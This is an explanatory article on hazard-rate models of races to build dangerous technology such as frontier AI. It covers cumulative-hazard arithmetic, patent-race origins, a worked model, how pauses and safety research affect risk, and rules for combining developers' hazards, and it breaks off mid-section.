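# Hazard-rate models of technology races in which every developer can cause a catastrophe

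## What these models describe and the arithmetic they use

A hazard-rate model of a technology race is a mathematical description of several developers, each a company or a state, competing to build the same powerful technology. Each developer's research can add to the chance, per month or per year, of a catastrophe. A catastrophe caused by any developer ends the race for everyone, so even a developer that took every precaution loses its prize. A developer's pace is how fast it pushes its research. A higher pace brings success sooner and usually adds danger.

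Most of the recent models were written with AI in mind. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favor a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be very hard to get. By September, Amodei was calling for the industry to pace frontier AI development, rival chief executives had voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed an open letter asking the US government to back the tools for doing so (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*).

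A developer that slows down alone gives up some of its chance at the prize and still faces the danger from its rivals. If it speeds up instead, it gets the whole improvement in its own odds, while part of the danger it adds falls on others, and it has no reason to count that part. Economists call this kind of uncounted harm to others an externality, and here it is the hazard externality. How much it speeds up the race and raises the chance of catastrophe depends on the numbers in the model.

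### Hazard rate, cumulative hazard and probability

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is 1% a month and the catastrophe has not happened by the start of March, the chance that it happens during March is about 1%.

The hazard rate added up over a period is the cumulative hazard, H. To turn H into a probability, cut the period into very short steps. The chance of getting through one step is 1 minus the small hazard in that step, and the chance of getting through them all is the product of those numbers. As the steps shrink, the product approaches e^(−H). So

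catastrophe probability = 1 − e^(−H).

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 1% a month for a year, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12 and a catastrophe probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly lower than H because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

| Cumulative hazard H | Catastrophe probability |
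|---|---|
| 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.29 | 25% |
| 0.69 (ln 2) | 50% |
| 1.39 (ln 4) | 75% |
| 2.30 (ln 10) | 90% |

Each additional 0.69 (ln 2) of cumulative hazard halves the chance of survival. A 75% chance of catastrophe leaves a 25% chance of survival, which is two halvings, so the cumulative hazard is ln 4, or about 1.39.

It is usually easier to reason in H and convert to a probability at the end, because hazards, unlike probabilities, add up over time. Three years at 1% a month give H = 0.36, which is a 30% probability of catastrophe. H is also better for comparing proportional cuts in risk. To model a safety regime that is equally effective in a dangerous scenario and a milder one, Gan has it remove the same fraction of cumulative hazard in both, about 63%. That lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40% in the dangerous scenario and from 25% to 10% in the milder one, so the same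 proportional cut in hazard is a reduction of 35 percentage points in the first and 15 in the second.

The hazard rate need not be constant. Gan's baseline covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The total hazard for the period is H = ln 4, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% from a judgment in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an input, not an estimate. He places three quarters of the hazard in roughly the last three months. If the rate is constant within each part, it is about 2% a month for the first fifteen months and about 35% a month for the last three.

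The formula holds only when the path of the hazard is known. Suppose H is equally likely to be 0 or 2.77. Its average is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe in the table. But the probability is 0 in one case and 94% in the other, so the overall probability is 47%. Uncertainty about how dangerous the work is, or how long it will go on, makes the probability of catastrophe lower than the one calculated from the average H.

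### Where the form comes from

Economists used hazard rates to model races long before anyone added a catastrophe to the models. In the older models, the event is a beneficial discovery.

In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm's investment determines its rate of success, the chance per unit of time that it completes the invention. The rate is constant, so the completion date follows an exponential distribution. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize. The rates of independent firms add, so three firms that each succeed at a rate of 0.2 a year produce the first success at a rate of 0.6 a year, after 20 months on average. A firm's chance of finishing first is its own rate divided by the total.

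In Loury's model, firms pay for their research once, at the start, and each firm invests less as rivals join. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) reformulates the model so that firms pay continuously until one succeeds, and each firm then invests more as rivals join. This seemingly small change in the timing of payment reverses one of Loury's main results, so the newer models' results may also depend on such assumptions.

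In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) let firms vary their effort over time up to a fixed final date, with a research cost that rises with the square of the effort. Once one firm succeeds, the others collect an imitator's payoff. A larger imitator's payoff makes every firm work more slowly, all the way up to the final date. The risky-race models use the same quantity as the loser's share, which is the fraction of the prize a developer receives when a rival wins safely.

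A risky race has a catastrophe rate as well as the success rate found in a patent race. Each rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens while the developers work, and in the simplest version whichever event comes first ends the game. Fudenberg and Koh say this shared disaster hazard is what separates their model from patent races. A rival's work can now cause a catastrophe that destroys the prize, in addition to letting the rival win it first.

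Some models of risky races don't treat success as random. In Gan's model, the computing power each lab puts into research determines when it finishes, so only the catastrophe is random. Fudenberg and Koh's two 2026 papers have no finish line. Firms earn profits continuously, and earn more when their own technology is better, until a disaster ends the profits.

These departures respond to an objection that Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues raised in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In the early models, a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of discovery, so a firm that has worked for ten years is in the same position as a newcomer. No firm can pull ahead, so the models hardly describe a race. The assumption does keep them simple, because a firm with the same chances every day has no reason to change its pace.

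### Choosing alone and choosing together

A racing equilibrium is a set of paces, one for each developer, at which no developer can gain by changing only its own pace. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium; in Reinganum's wording, each firm maximizes its own payoff and takes its rivals' strategies as given. An equilibrium can be bad for every developer, because it requires only that none of them can do better by acting alone.

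The joint optimum is the common pace that maximizes the developers' total payoff. The gap between this and the equilibrium pace is the usual measure of the loss from rivalry. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski 2008) computes both for a patent race between two identical firms, with no danger involved. When the winner takes a prize of 0.23 and the loser gets nothing, each firm in equilibrium works at a rate of 0.167, while two colluding firms would choose 0.085. Rivalry roughly doubles the effort, and the firms' combined value falls from 0.146 to 0.128. If the loser can instead imitate at once and for free, so that both receive 0.23, the equilibrium effort is 0.073 and the joint optimum is 0.129, because each firm works less in the hope that the other will make the discovery. So even without danger, firms go too fast when losing is worth less to them than continuing the race, and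 too slowly when it is worth more.

A joint optimum in these models counts only the developers' payoffs. It leaves out the difference between what an innovation returns to society and what it returns to the firms. Doraszelski cites a survey of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return was 56% for society and 25% for the firms. In a risky race, a joint optimum also leaves out the harm a catastrophe does to people with no stake in any developer. Gan makes the same reservation about his own benchmark. A joint optimum may therefore still be much too fast for the public.

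A contest function converts the developers' efforts or arrival dates into their chances of winning the prize. Loury's divides a firm's own rate by the total rate. It depends only on ratios, so if every firm doubles its rate, their chances stay the same. Gan uses a logit function, which depends on differences between arrival dates, so each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by a fixed factor. With his fitted value, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

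The best-known formal model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has the same kind of prize, but only the winning team can cause a disaster. Each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, builds the AI. The chance of disaster then depends only on that team's safety level.

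That is winner-only risk. The alternative, every-developer risk, is the assumption that each contestant's work can cause the catastrophe, whether or not it wins.

### A small worked model

A version small enough to solve by hand needs only a few ingredients. Its figures are illustrations, not estimates of any real danger.

There are N developers. Developer i chooses a pace xᵢ and holds it. It succeeds at rate xᵢ, as in the patent races, and its work adds c·xᵢ² to the hazard rate of a catastrophe, where c measures how dangerous the technology is. If somebody succeeds before any catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 0.5. If the catastrophe comes first, everyone gets 0. Developers discount later prizes at rate r. Research costs nothing, so the risk of catastrophe is the only reason to choose a slower pace.

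The loser's share of 0.5 has a counterpart in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, where a parameter called enmity runs from 0 to 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. A loser's share of 0.5 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5, because a safe world in which a rival won is still worth half the prize to the loser.

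Making the hazard proportional to the square of a developer's pace is a modeling choice that strongly affects the results. A developer that doubles its pace succeeds at twice the rate but creates four times the hazard, so each unit of progress carries twice as much danger. If the hazard were c·xᵢ instead, danger per unit of progress would be the same at every pace, and slowing down would delay the catastrophe without making it less likely to come before success.

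Now let all N developers work at a common pace x. Successes arrive at a total rate of Nx. If the hazards simply add, the total hazard rate is N·c·x². In any short interval in which one of the two events occurs, the chance that it is the catastrophe equals the hazard's part of the combined rate. The rates never change, so the same fraction holds for the race as a whole:

chance that catastrophe comes before success = N·c·x² / (Nx + N·c·x²) = cx / (1 + cx).

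With three developers, paces in successes per year, and c equal to one year:

| Common pace x | Total success rate (per year) | Total hazard rate (per year) | Average time to the first event | Chance that catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 3 years | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 13 months | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 5 months | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 months | 50% |

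The number of developers cancels out of the formula. Adding a fourth developer at the same pace makes the race end sooner on average, but doesn't change the odds of success versus catastrophe. More competitors can therefore make the race more dangerous only by changing the pace each developer chooses.

The last row also shows why the known-path condition matters. Three developers at pace 1 would take four months on average to succeed if nothing went wrong, and four months at a hazard rate of 3 a year give H = 1. With that value, the formula 1 − e^(−H) gives a 63% probability of catastrophe. The correct probability is 50%, because the length of the race is random and many races end in success before much hazard has built up.

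The externality is easier to see when developers work at different paces. If one developer works at pace 1 and the other two at 0.25, the average pace is 0.5 and the chance that catastrophe comes first is 43%. If all three worked at 0.5, the chance would be 33%. The fast developer produces about 89% of the hazard and wins two out of three races that end safely. The two slow developers are exposed to that hazard too, and neither could remove much of it by changing its own pace.

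## Choosing what makes one developer's work dangerous

In the worked model, a developer's hazard is c·x², so it depends only on how fast the developer is currently working. A developer that stops is safe, however capable the systems it has already built, and it learns nothing during a long pause. The published models make quite different assumptions, and the choice matters most for a pause, which removes all the danger in some models and can add to it in others.

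Much of the difference comes from two kinds of hazard. State hazard is the danger from having a system of a given capability, and it builds up over time. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable system, whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a lab takes two years instead of one to move between two capability levels, spending twice as long at each level on the way, its state hazard doubles and its step hazard stays the same.

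### Danger from advancing or deploying

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that only advancing the technology is dangerous. Technology improves at a fixed speed until a firm stops for good. The hazard rate is λ(x), where x is the level the technology has reached. When the advance ends, the hazard rate drops to zero, and firms go on earning profits from what they have already built.

This can be pictured as a cliff edge at an unknown technology level. Disaster strikes when a firm's technology crosses the edge, and a firm that stops before it never causes a disaster. A constant λ means that the edge's position follows an exponential distribution. In some of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 per unit of technology. The chance of having crossed the edge is then 22% after one unit of progress, 46% after two and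 69% after three.

In the cliff-edge picture, a temporary pause would only postpone the danger, because the edge doesn't move while the firm waits. The next unit of progress is as dangerous after a ten-year pause as it was before.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) assume that the danger comes from deploying the technology. Two states compete for a strategic advantage over a series of periods. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, it either waits or tries to deploy some version of the technology, up to the most capable one its knowledge allows. Deploying that most capable version causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and deploying the version one level below it causes one with a smaller probability, δ₁. Waiting carries no risk, and in every period a state has a fixed chance of moving up a knowledge level. A state at level 3 has mastered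 the technology and can't cause a disaster.

These probabilities are per attempt, but they convert to hazards. An attempt with a 20% chance of disaster adds −ln(0.8), or 0.22, to cumulative hazard. Attempts can also fail harmlessly, and then the state may try again. In the paper's numerical examples, the weaker version fails harmlessly half the time and the stronger one only 5% of the time. Suppose a state at level 2 has no rival, learns nothing more, and keeps trying until it either wins or causes a disaster. If the stronger version has a 20% chance of disaster per attempt and the weaker one 5%, the overall chances are 21% and 10%. The weaker version has a quarter of the risk per attempt but about half the risk overall, because it needs more attempts on average.

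A pause helps much more here than at the cliff edge. In the paper's example, a state has a 25% chance of learning per period, so a state at level 2 takes four periods on average to reach full mastery. Its own deployment is then safe, but it is still exposed to its rival's actions in the meantime.

### Danger that continues during a pause

Both of these models make existing technology harmless as long as nobody advances or deploys anything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption. A safety threshold, which stands for something like the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a steady rate g whatever the firms do. While the most advanced capability is at or below the threshold, the hazard is zero. At a distance D above it, the hazard rate is

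λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D),

where λ₀ allows for a sudden jump in danger at the threshold and φ(D) grows with distance, but never at an increasing rate.

A firm that pauses at distance D has to wait D/g for the threshold to catch up. The danger continues throughout the wait, though it shrinks as the gap closes. In this model, pace affects the hazard only by determining how far above the threshold the firm gets.

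The total hazard depends heavily on when we stop counting it. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 a year for each unit of distance above the threshold, with no jump, and the threshold rises by 0.25 units a year. A firm starts level with the threshold, gains two units of capability, and then pauses until it is safe again.

| | Pace of 0.5 units a year | Pace of 1 unit a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to gain two units | 4 years | 2 years |
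| Hazard during the advance | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Wait for the threshold | 4 years | 6 years |
| Hazard during the wait | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Total hazard | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Catastrophe probability | 33% | 45% |

Any model with state hazard needs a decision about when the danger ends. If the count ends when the firm reaches its target, the faster firm looks safer because it spent less time above the threshold. If the count continues, the faster firm's longer wait after reaching the target more than cancels that advantage, since it also arrives further above the threshold. Gan ends the danger when AI surpasses human scientists, assuming that a system that capable and still under control could, for example, help align its successors.

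In the conclusion of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh sketch a harsher version of their model, in which the danger from the highest level of technology reached so far never goes away. In their main model, a firm choosing between one more step and stopping at once, while its rival stands still, stops when the proportional gain in profit from advancing falls to the hazard λ. If the danger is permanent, the firm faces λ whether it stops or not, and advancing adds only the increase in λ. The firm then stops when the proportional gain falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard rises with technology and r is the discount rate.

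Suppose r is 5% a year, technology advances one unit a year, and each unit adds two percentage points to the hazard rate. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, the firm in the main model stops when advancing adds less than 10% a year to profits, and the firm facing permanent danger stops when it adds less than about 13%. If the hazard rate is 30% instead, the first firm's threshold rises to 30%, so it stops sooner, while the second firm's threshold falls to about 6%, so it keeps going for longer. Fudenberg and Koh call the second firm's response a "nothing left to lose" effect, because its future is already worth so little that a bit more danger hardly matters.

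### Safety knowledge and the value of a month

Gan's two papers use the same hazard function, which has both kinds of hazard and a stock of safety knowledge that reduces them:

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

F is the capability of the most advanced system, on a scale from 0 at the start of the dangerous period to 1 at the end. h(F) is the state hazard per month at that capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the pace of progress, dF/dt, converts it to a hazard per month. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards by the same factor, so each additional 0.69 (ln 2) of it halves the total hazard at a given capability and pace.

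In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research at the usual effort adds 0.086 to S. A year adds 1.03, which multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Gan assumes that knowledge gained on current systems also protects against future ones.

During a pause in capability research, step hazard stops and state hazard continues, but safety research continues too. A pause therefore adds exposure now and lowers the hazard later. Gan measures the balance with what he calls the value of a month, the cumulative hazard a lab avoids by slowing its research enough to arrive one month later. If x is the share of computing power a lab puts into capability research, H(x) the cumulative hazard and T(x) the arrival date, then

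value of a month = H′(x) / (−T′(x)).

The ratio divides the hazard that a little more research adds by the time it saves. A value of 1% a month means that a month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. At full speed in the baseline, with half of computing power going to capability research, the value is 8.3% a month. Extra knowledge adds about 10.8 points and longer exposure subtracts about 2.6. If the same total danger is spread over nine months instead of 18, the contribution from knowledge barely changes, but the amount subtracted for exposure rises to 6.4 points because each month at a given capability level is more dangerous.

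The value of a month can also be negative, which means that slowing down adds danger. The plainest case is state hazard with no learning. Without safety knowledge, cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) · (time spent per unit of capability) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

A slower pace raises the first integral but does not change the second. When Gan sets learning to zero in his baseline, the value of a month is negative at every research share.

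Learning alone isn't enough to make delay helpful. Suppose there is no step hazard and state hazard is the same at every capability level. Knowledge still accumulates and the danger still falls each month, but at the same rate whether or not the lab hurries, so going slower only adds months of exposure at the end. Delay helps in Gan's baseline because the lab knows more when it reaches the more dangerous levels and takes the more dangerous steps.

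Gan also works out the value of a short pause at different dates. It is

(knowledge gained per month) × (hazard still ahead) − (current state hazard),

if the lab afterwards resumes exactly the path it would have followed. At the start of the 18-month period the hazard still ahead is 1.386 and the current state hazard is only about 0.002 a month, so a month of pause saves about 0.12 of cumulative hazard. The value turns negative at month 15.9. By then the existing system is dangerous and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. If the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety during the pause, the pause stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If all the computing power goes to customers, it stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

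With these numbers, a twelve-month pause at the outset lowers the catastrophe probability from 75% to 40%. The pause adds 0.018 to cumulative hazard through exposure but cuts the hazard accumulated afterwards from 1.386 to 0.493. This isn't evidence that pauses work, because Gan chose the yield of safety research so that this pause would give 40%, the AI Futures Project's figure for a different policy. He says that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

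The case for pausing early weakens only slightly if safety research on weak systems is less productive and some of its lessons don't carry over to stronger ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability work to safety. If the yield of safety research triples over the period, starting immediately is still best. If instead only half of the knowledge survives to the end, the best start is month 2.1, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. With both changes together, the best start is month 9.2, and the pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate start.

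### Why the shape of the hazard curve matters

The worked model can show how the benefit of slowing down depends on the relation between pace and hazard. Take one developer that succeeds at rate x, and let its hazard be proportional to its pace, c·x, instead of c·x². The chance that catastrophe comes before success is

cx / (x + cx) = c / (1 + c).

The developer's pace does not affect the chance of catastrophe. With c = 1, a developer at pace 1 has a hazard rate of 1 a year and works for six months on average before succeeding or causing a catastrophe. At pace 0.25, the hazard rate is a quarter as large but the work lasts four times as long on average, so the chance of catastrophe is 50% at both paces.

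More generally, if the hazard is c·x^p, the chance is c·x^(p−1) / (1 + c·x^(p−1)). The exponent p decides whether slowing down helps. With c = 1 and pace in successes per year:

| Hazard rate | Pace 1 | Pace 0.5 | Pace 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, whatever the pace (p = 0) | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Proportional to pace (p = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional to the square of pace (p = 2) | 50% | 33% | 20% |
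| Proportional to the cube of pace (p = 3) | 50% | 20% | 6% |

The top row is pure state hazard, where slowing down lowers a developer's chance of succeeding safely. The second row is pure step hazard. Slowing down improves that chance only when the hazard rises faster than the pace.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find the same dividing line for a whole economy that runs dangerous experiments as it grows. Running the experiments sooner doesn't change their cumulative risk unless the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, in which case faster growth is more dangerous.

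A developer's hazard rate may rise faster than its pace because hurrying leads it to skip tests, but steady learning can produce the same effect even if the developer is careful. Suppose the only hazard is step hazard, which would total 1 over the whole climb without safety knowledge, and that knowledge grows by 1 a year, close to Gan's baseline rate. A climb at a steady pace then accumulates a total hazard of 0.79 if it takes six months, 0.63 if it takes one year, 0.43 if it takes two years, and 0.25 if it takes four. On slow climbs, halving the pace nearly halves the total hazard, as it does under the c·x² form, so the square in the worked model can be read as a rough stand-in for learning over time.

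It leaves out state hazard, however, and with even a little of that, the slowest pace is no longer the safest. Suppose the developer's systems contribute a constant 0.04 a year on top of c·x², with c = 1. The chance of catastrophe is 51% at pace 1 and 37% at pace 0.5, and reaches its lowest value, 29%, at pace 0.2. Below that it rises again, to 46% at pace 0.05, because success ends the exposure to existing systems and a slower developer takes longer to succeed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when a risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero, partly because growth brings protective technologies sooner and makes people willing to pay more for safety. The worked model includes neither of these effects.

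### Three checks on a hazard function

Before adding a hazard function to a race model, it helps to work out the hazard it gives at zero pace, at double pace and after a long pause.

| Source of danger | At zero pace | At double pace | On resuming after a long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an unknown technology level | No hazard | Hazard rate doubles; total for the same progress is unchanged | Same danger ahead as before |
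| Each attempt to deploy | No hazard | Twice as many attempts, with less learning between them | Less danger per attempt, or none |
| Distance above a safety threshold | Hazard continues and falls | No change at first, then more hazard as distance grows | None until capability passes the threshold again |
| State and step hazard with safety knowledge | State hazard continues and falls | Step hazard rate doubles; less time at each level, but less knowledge | Less danger at every later level |
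| Worked model, c·x² | No hazard | Hazard rate is four times as high; total for the same progress doubles | Same danger ahead as before |

The zero-pace check shows whether a model counts the danger from systems that already exist. If the hazard falls to zero when work stops, the model's assumptions already rule out a pause doing harm by prolonging exposure to those systems.

At double pace, the figure to look at is the hazard per unit of progress, because the developer also finishes in half the time.

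A long pause tests whether a model lets anything improve with time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threshold rises even if nobody works on safety. In Gan's model, half of the usual learning continues without any dedicated computing power. In the worked model nothing improves, so a developer that stops for five years faces the same odds when it resumes. The model can therefore represent the benefit of working more slowly, but not of waiting.

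## Combining the developers' hazards into total risk

The worked model adds the developers' hazards together, so three developers at the same pace create three times as much danger per month as one. Other models combine hazards differently, and the totals can differ a lot. In one example, one developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other has a 25% chance. The riskier developer is more advanced and wins the race.

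| Rule | Total risk | Physical assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of independent hazards | 32.5% | Each developer can cause its own catastrophe, for its own reasons |
| Frontier alone | 25% | The danger depends on capability, and the leader meets all of it first |
| Winner only | 25% | Only the winner puts its system to use |
| Weighted average, three quarters on the winner | 21% | The winner and loser divide one fixed amount of danger |
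| Sum divided by the number of developers | 18% | A developer's work becomes less dangerous as rivals join |

### Adding independent hazards

If each developer's potential catastrophe has its own causes, the hazard rates add at every moment, and so do the cumulative hazards:

H = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N.

The overall chance of survival, e^(−H), is the product of the individual chances. If three developers each have a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the total risk is 27.1%. Adding the percentages would give 30%, which is too high because it counts more than once the cases where two or three developers would have caused a catastrophe. Cumulative hazards can be added without this correction. A 10% risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.105, and three of those add up to 0.316, which converts to a total risk of 27.1%.

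Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the product form as their base case. Their players buy computing power and divide it between performance, which raises the chance of winning, and safety. Each player's safety level s is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or 90%. The chance that no player causes a disaster is

σ = [s₁/(1 + s₁)] × [s₂/(1 + s₂)] × … × [s_N/(1 + s_N)],

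and it is the same whoever wins. For comparison, they also solve a version with winner-only risk. There the chance of a safe outcome is the average of s/(1 + s) over the players, weighted by each player's chance of winning. Some of their results hold under only one of the two rules.

Under the product rule, the total risk is at least as high as the least safe developer's risk. One developer's caution lowers the total by fewer percentage points when its rivals are riskier. If two rivals have a 10% risk each, a third developer that cuts its own risk from 10% to zero lowers the total from 27.1% to 19%. If the rivals have a 50% risk each, the same cut lowers the total only from 77.5% to 75%. The cut removes 0.105 of cumulative hazard in both cases.

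### Averages and shared frontiers

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of putting the technology into use without a disaster. Only the winner's level matters in the main model. In an extension, overall safety is

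γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety),

where γ lies between 0.5 and 1. The reason for including the loser is that real races often proceed through a series of tests. The United States, for instance, failed in a satellite test in December 1957 before succeeding two months later. If every test carries some risk, the loser's tests are dangerous too.

An average is a poor way to represent a catastrophe that any developer can cause alone, however. If both states are 90% safe, the average is 90% whatever the value of γ, but two independent tests with a 10% risk each leave an 81% chance of survival. If one state is perfectly safe and the other is certain to cause a disaster, equal weights give a 50% chance of survival, although it should be zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that their formula matches the weighted-sum rule from the economics of public goods, where one contributor's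 extra effort can make up for another's neglect. The average does fit a race with a single dangerous test, where γ is the chance that the winner is the one to run it.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the hazard depends only on the frontier, meaning the most advanced developer's technology. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rival's technology doesn't affect the hazard even if it is nearly as advanced as the leader's. The threshold for catastrophe is unknown but the same for everyone, so a follower is safe at any level the leader has already passed.

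Alternatively, each firm can have its own edge, positioned independently of the others. With the growing hazard used in some of their examples, one firm that advances two units has a 46% chance of going over the edge. If its rival advances one unit, the total risk is still 46% with a common edge, but 58% with separate ones. If both firms advance two units, the total risk is 46% with a common edge and 71% with separate ones.

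A common edge is most plausible for step hazard, when the developers use similar methods and take similar care. If a careful leader takes a step safely, that isn't much evidence that a careless follower will. The frontier rule is harder to defend for state hazard. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger comes from existing systems that are too far ahead of safety, and that two such systems are no more dangerous than one, though presumably either could go wrong. In the conclusion to *Racing to Ruin*, they consider a version where a close second matters almost as much as the leader. They conjecture that a firm that stops would then make the race safer for its rivals, which might embolden them to continue for longer.

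The frontier rule also suits developers that share everything they learn. Gan models an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all labs work from one frontier and the industry has only that frontier's hazard. The frontier advances at a speed set by the average of the labs' research shares, so three labs that pool their findings advance no faster than one lab working alone at the same research share. If pooling made them faster, they would reach the dangerous levels sooner and with less safety knowledge.

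### Scaling hazard with the number of developers

When the labs have separate frontiers, Gan adds up their hazards and divides by the number of labs:

industry hazard = (1/N) × [H(x₁) + H(x₂) + … + H(x_N)].

As before, x is a lab's research share and H(x) is the cumulative hazard that goes with it. If every lab chooses the same x, the industry hazard is H(x) for any number of labs. In an alternative version, Gan fixes each lab's hazard at H(x)/3, so the total is N × H(x)/3 and rises with each new lab. The two versions agree only for three labs. At the research share in Gan's baseline, they give these catastrophe probabilities:

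| Number of labs | Hazard divided by N | Hazard fixed per lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 37% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 84% |
| 5 | 75% | 90% |

Gan divides by N to isolate the effect of competition on incentives, and he notes that this does not estimate the physical risk of adding a frontier. Taken literally, the division would make every lab's work safer whenever a rival entered. With two labs, each contributes a cumulative hazard of 0.69. When a third joins, each contributes 0.46, although the first two have changed nothing. That could make sense if the labs were dividing a fixed stock of computing power, but in Gan's model each lab keeps its own as others join. The fixed version, which does not divide by N, is the ordinary sum of independent hazards and is better for estimating how much danger another lab adds.

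The scaling also determines whether an outside risk estimate applies to the whole industry or to each lab. In Gan's baseline, 75% is the total risk from three labs, so each lab's risk is 37%. If 75% were the risk from each lab, and the labs were independent, the total would be 98%.

### Developers that are safe or unsafe together

Treating the developers' hazards as independent is a strong assumption, because rival developers read the same research and often use similar training methods. An undetected flaw in a shared method could make all of them dangerous. If the shared methods turn out to be safe, every developer is less dangerous than people feared.

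Suppose that three developers each have a hazard rate of 1% a month for 24 months. If the rates are known and the hazards are independent, H = 0.72 and the probability of catastrophe is 51%. Now suppose that all three rates are multiplied by the same unknown number, which is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The average hazard is unchanged, but the probability of catastrophe is zero if the multiplier is 0 and 76% if it is 2, so the overall probability falls to 38%.

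Only part of that drop comes from the developers sharing a multiplier. If each had its own multiplier, drawn independently, the total would be 47%. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore lowers the total by about 4 percentage points, and sharing the multiplier lowers it by another 9. Each developer's risk is 19% either way, but sharing makes the dangerous cases more likely to coincide.

For three developers with a 10% risk each, the total risk is 10% if their catastrophes would always coincide, 27.1% if they are independent and 30% if they could never coincide. Shared causes push the total toward 10%.

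They also change the effect of adding developers. Ten independent developers, each with a hazard of 1% a month, have a 91% chance of causing a catastrophe within 24 months. With the shared multiplier, the chance is just under 50%, and adding developers cannot raise it above 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the technology is harmless whichever developer has it.

When the developers share a multiplier, time without a catastrophe is evidence that the multiplier is low. If 24 months pass without one, the chance that the multiplier is 2 falls from 50% to 19%. The expected hazard rate for the three developers together falls from 3% a month to 1.1%, even though none of them has become more careful. Keeping the rate at 3% would overstate the danger in later years.

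Another kind of dependence arises when a single event appears in several developers' risk figures. Suppose that each developer's hazard rate is 1% a month, and that 0.4 points of this is the chance of the same war between states. The war can happen only once, so it should enter the sum once:

total hazard rate = 0.4% + 3 × 0.6% = 2.2% a month.

Over 24 months that gives a 41% chance of catastrophe. Adding the three published rates would count the war three times and raise the figure to 51%.

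The example is plausible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five kinds of catastrophe that could follow from AI development. One is a preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI (AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain). This risk comes from the race between states rather than from an accident in one developer's laboratory, so it needs its own term in the hazard.

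Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the five risks as independent, and explain that rejecting one hypothesis gives little reason to reject the others. That isn't enough to justify adding the hazards, because two of the risks, preventive war and the use of AGI to seize world power, become more likely if AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. A modeler who is unsure about that advantage should treat it as a shared multiplier on both hazards.

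### When the exposure ends

A model with several developers can assume either that one developer's success ends the danger from the others or that the danger continues. This choice can affect total risk as much as the rule for combining hazards.

In the worked model, the first success ends the race for everyone, so the number of developers cancels out of the total risk. At cx = 0.1, the total risk is 9% whether there is one developer or five.

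Now let every developer carry on until it succeeds itself. Each has a 1/(1 + cx), or 91%, chance of succeeding before it causes a catastrophe, and all of them must do so:

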